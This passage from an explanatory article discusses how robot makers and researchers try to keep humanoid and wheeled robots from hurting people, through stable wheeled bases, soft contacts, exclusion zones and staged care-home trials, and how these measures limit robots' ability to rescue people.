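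Other makers use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder says the robot "will not fall". The heavy base makes a fall much less likely, and the robot can usually stop without losing its balance. But wheels don't climb stairs, and any robot can tip if it reaches too far or if someone strong pulls on its arm. Cobot, which also makes wheeled robots with arms, limits their speed to walking pace and avoids giving them a powerful grip.

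Prather and Keller mention soft contact points, airbags, a low centre of mass, and overhead supports in hazardous areas. Soft contact points and airbags lower the peak force without the robot having to interpret the scene, so they are easier to test than a danger detector. Overhead supports could prevent falls, but only where someone has installed them.

Some of these remedies help with rescue, and others prevent it. A soft, stable robot is a better rescuer because it can brace itself and hold someone without bruising them. A robot that backs away or kneels whenever a person approaches can't pull anyone out of danger. Its maker would have to add a way to override the retreat during a rescue, and that override would need the same proof of good judgement as an exception to the force limit.

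### Limits on where robots may work

The simplest remedy is to keep humanoids away from people who could get hurt. A cage works whatever software the robot runs, and an inspector can check it by looking. Prather and Keller describe a less restrictive option: the robot stands nearly motionless when someone enters a zone around it. As an illustration, they suggest a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed. Before that adjustment, the zone for a robot 1.8 metres tall would cover about 10 square metres, the size of a small bedroom.

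The zone is practical in a warehouse aisle but not in most homes. ISO's planned standard for balancing robots won't help in homes, because it will cover only workplaces closed to the public. Noble Machines, a California company, argues for sending humanoids into mines, factories and construction sites so that people can stay away from toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. Keeping people away from those sites would also protect them from the robots.

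Separation also prevents a robot from reaching most of the people it might rescue. A robot that has to stay its own height away from everyone can't catch a resident who falls or pull a child back from a road.

Some places, such as care homes, are easier to control than a street but harder to control than a factory. A care home can map its corridors, train its staff, record which residents are frail and keep visiting children away from a robot while it works. Its managers could begin by using a wheeled robot in one corridor to catch residents who fall, if those residents have agreed to wear a harness. A laboratory could test the robot with the actual floor, harness and range of body weights, and staff could record every catch and false alarm before the managers allowed the robot anywhere else.
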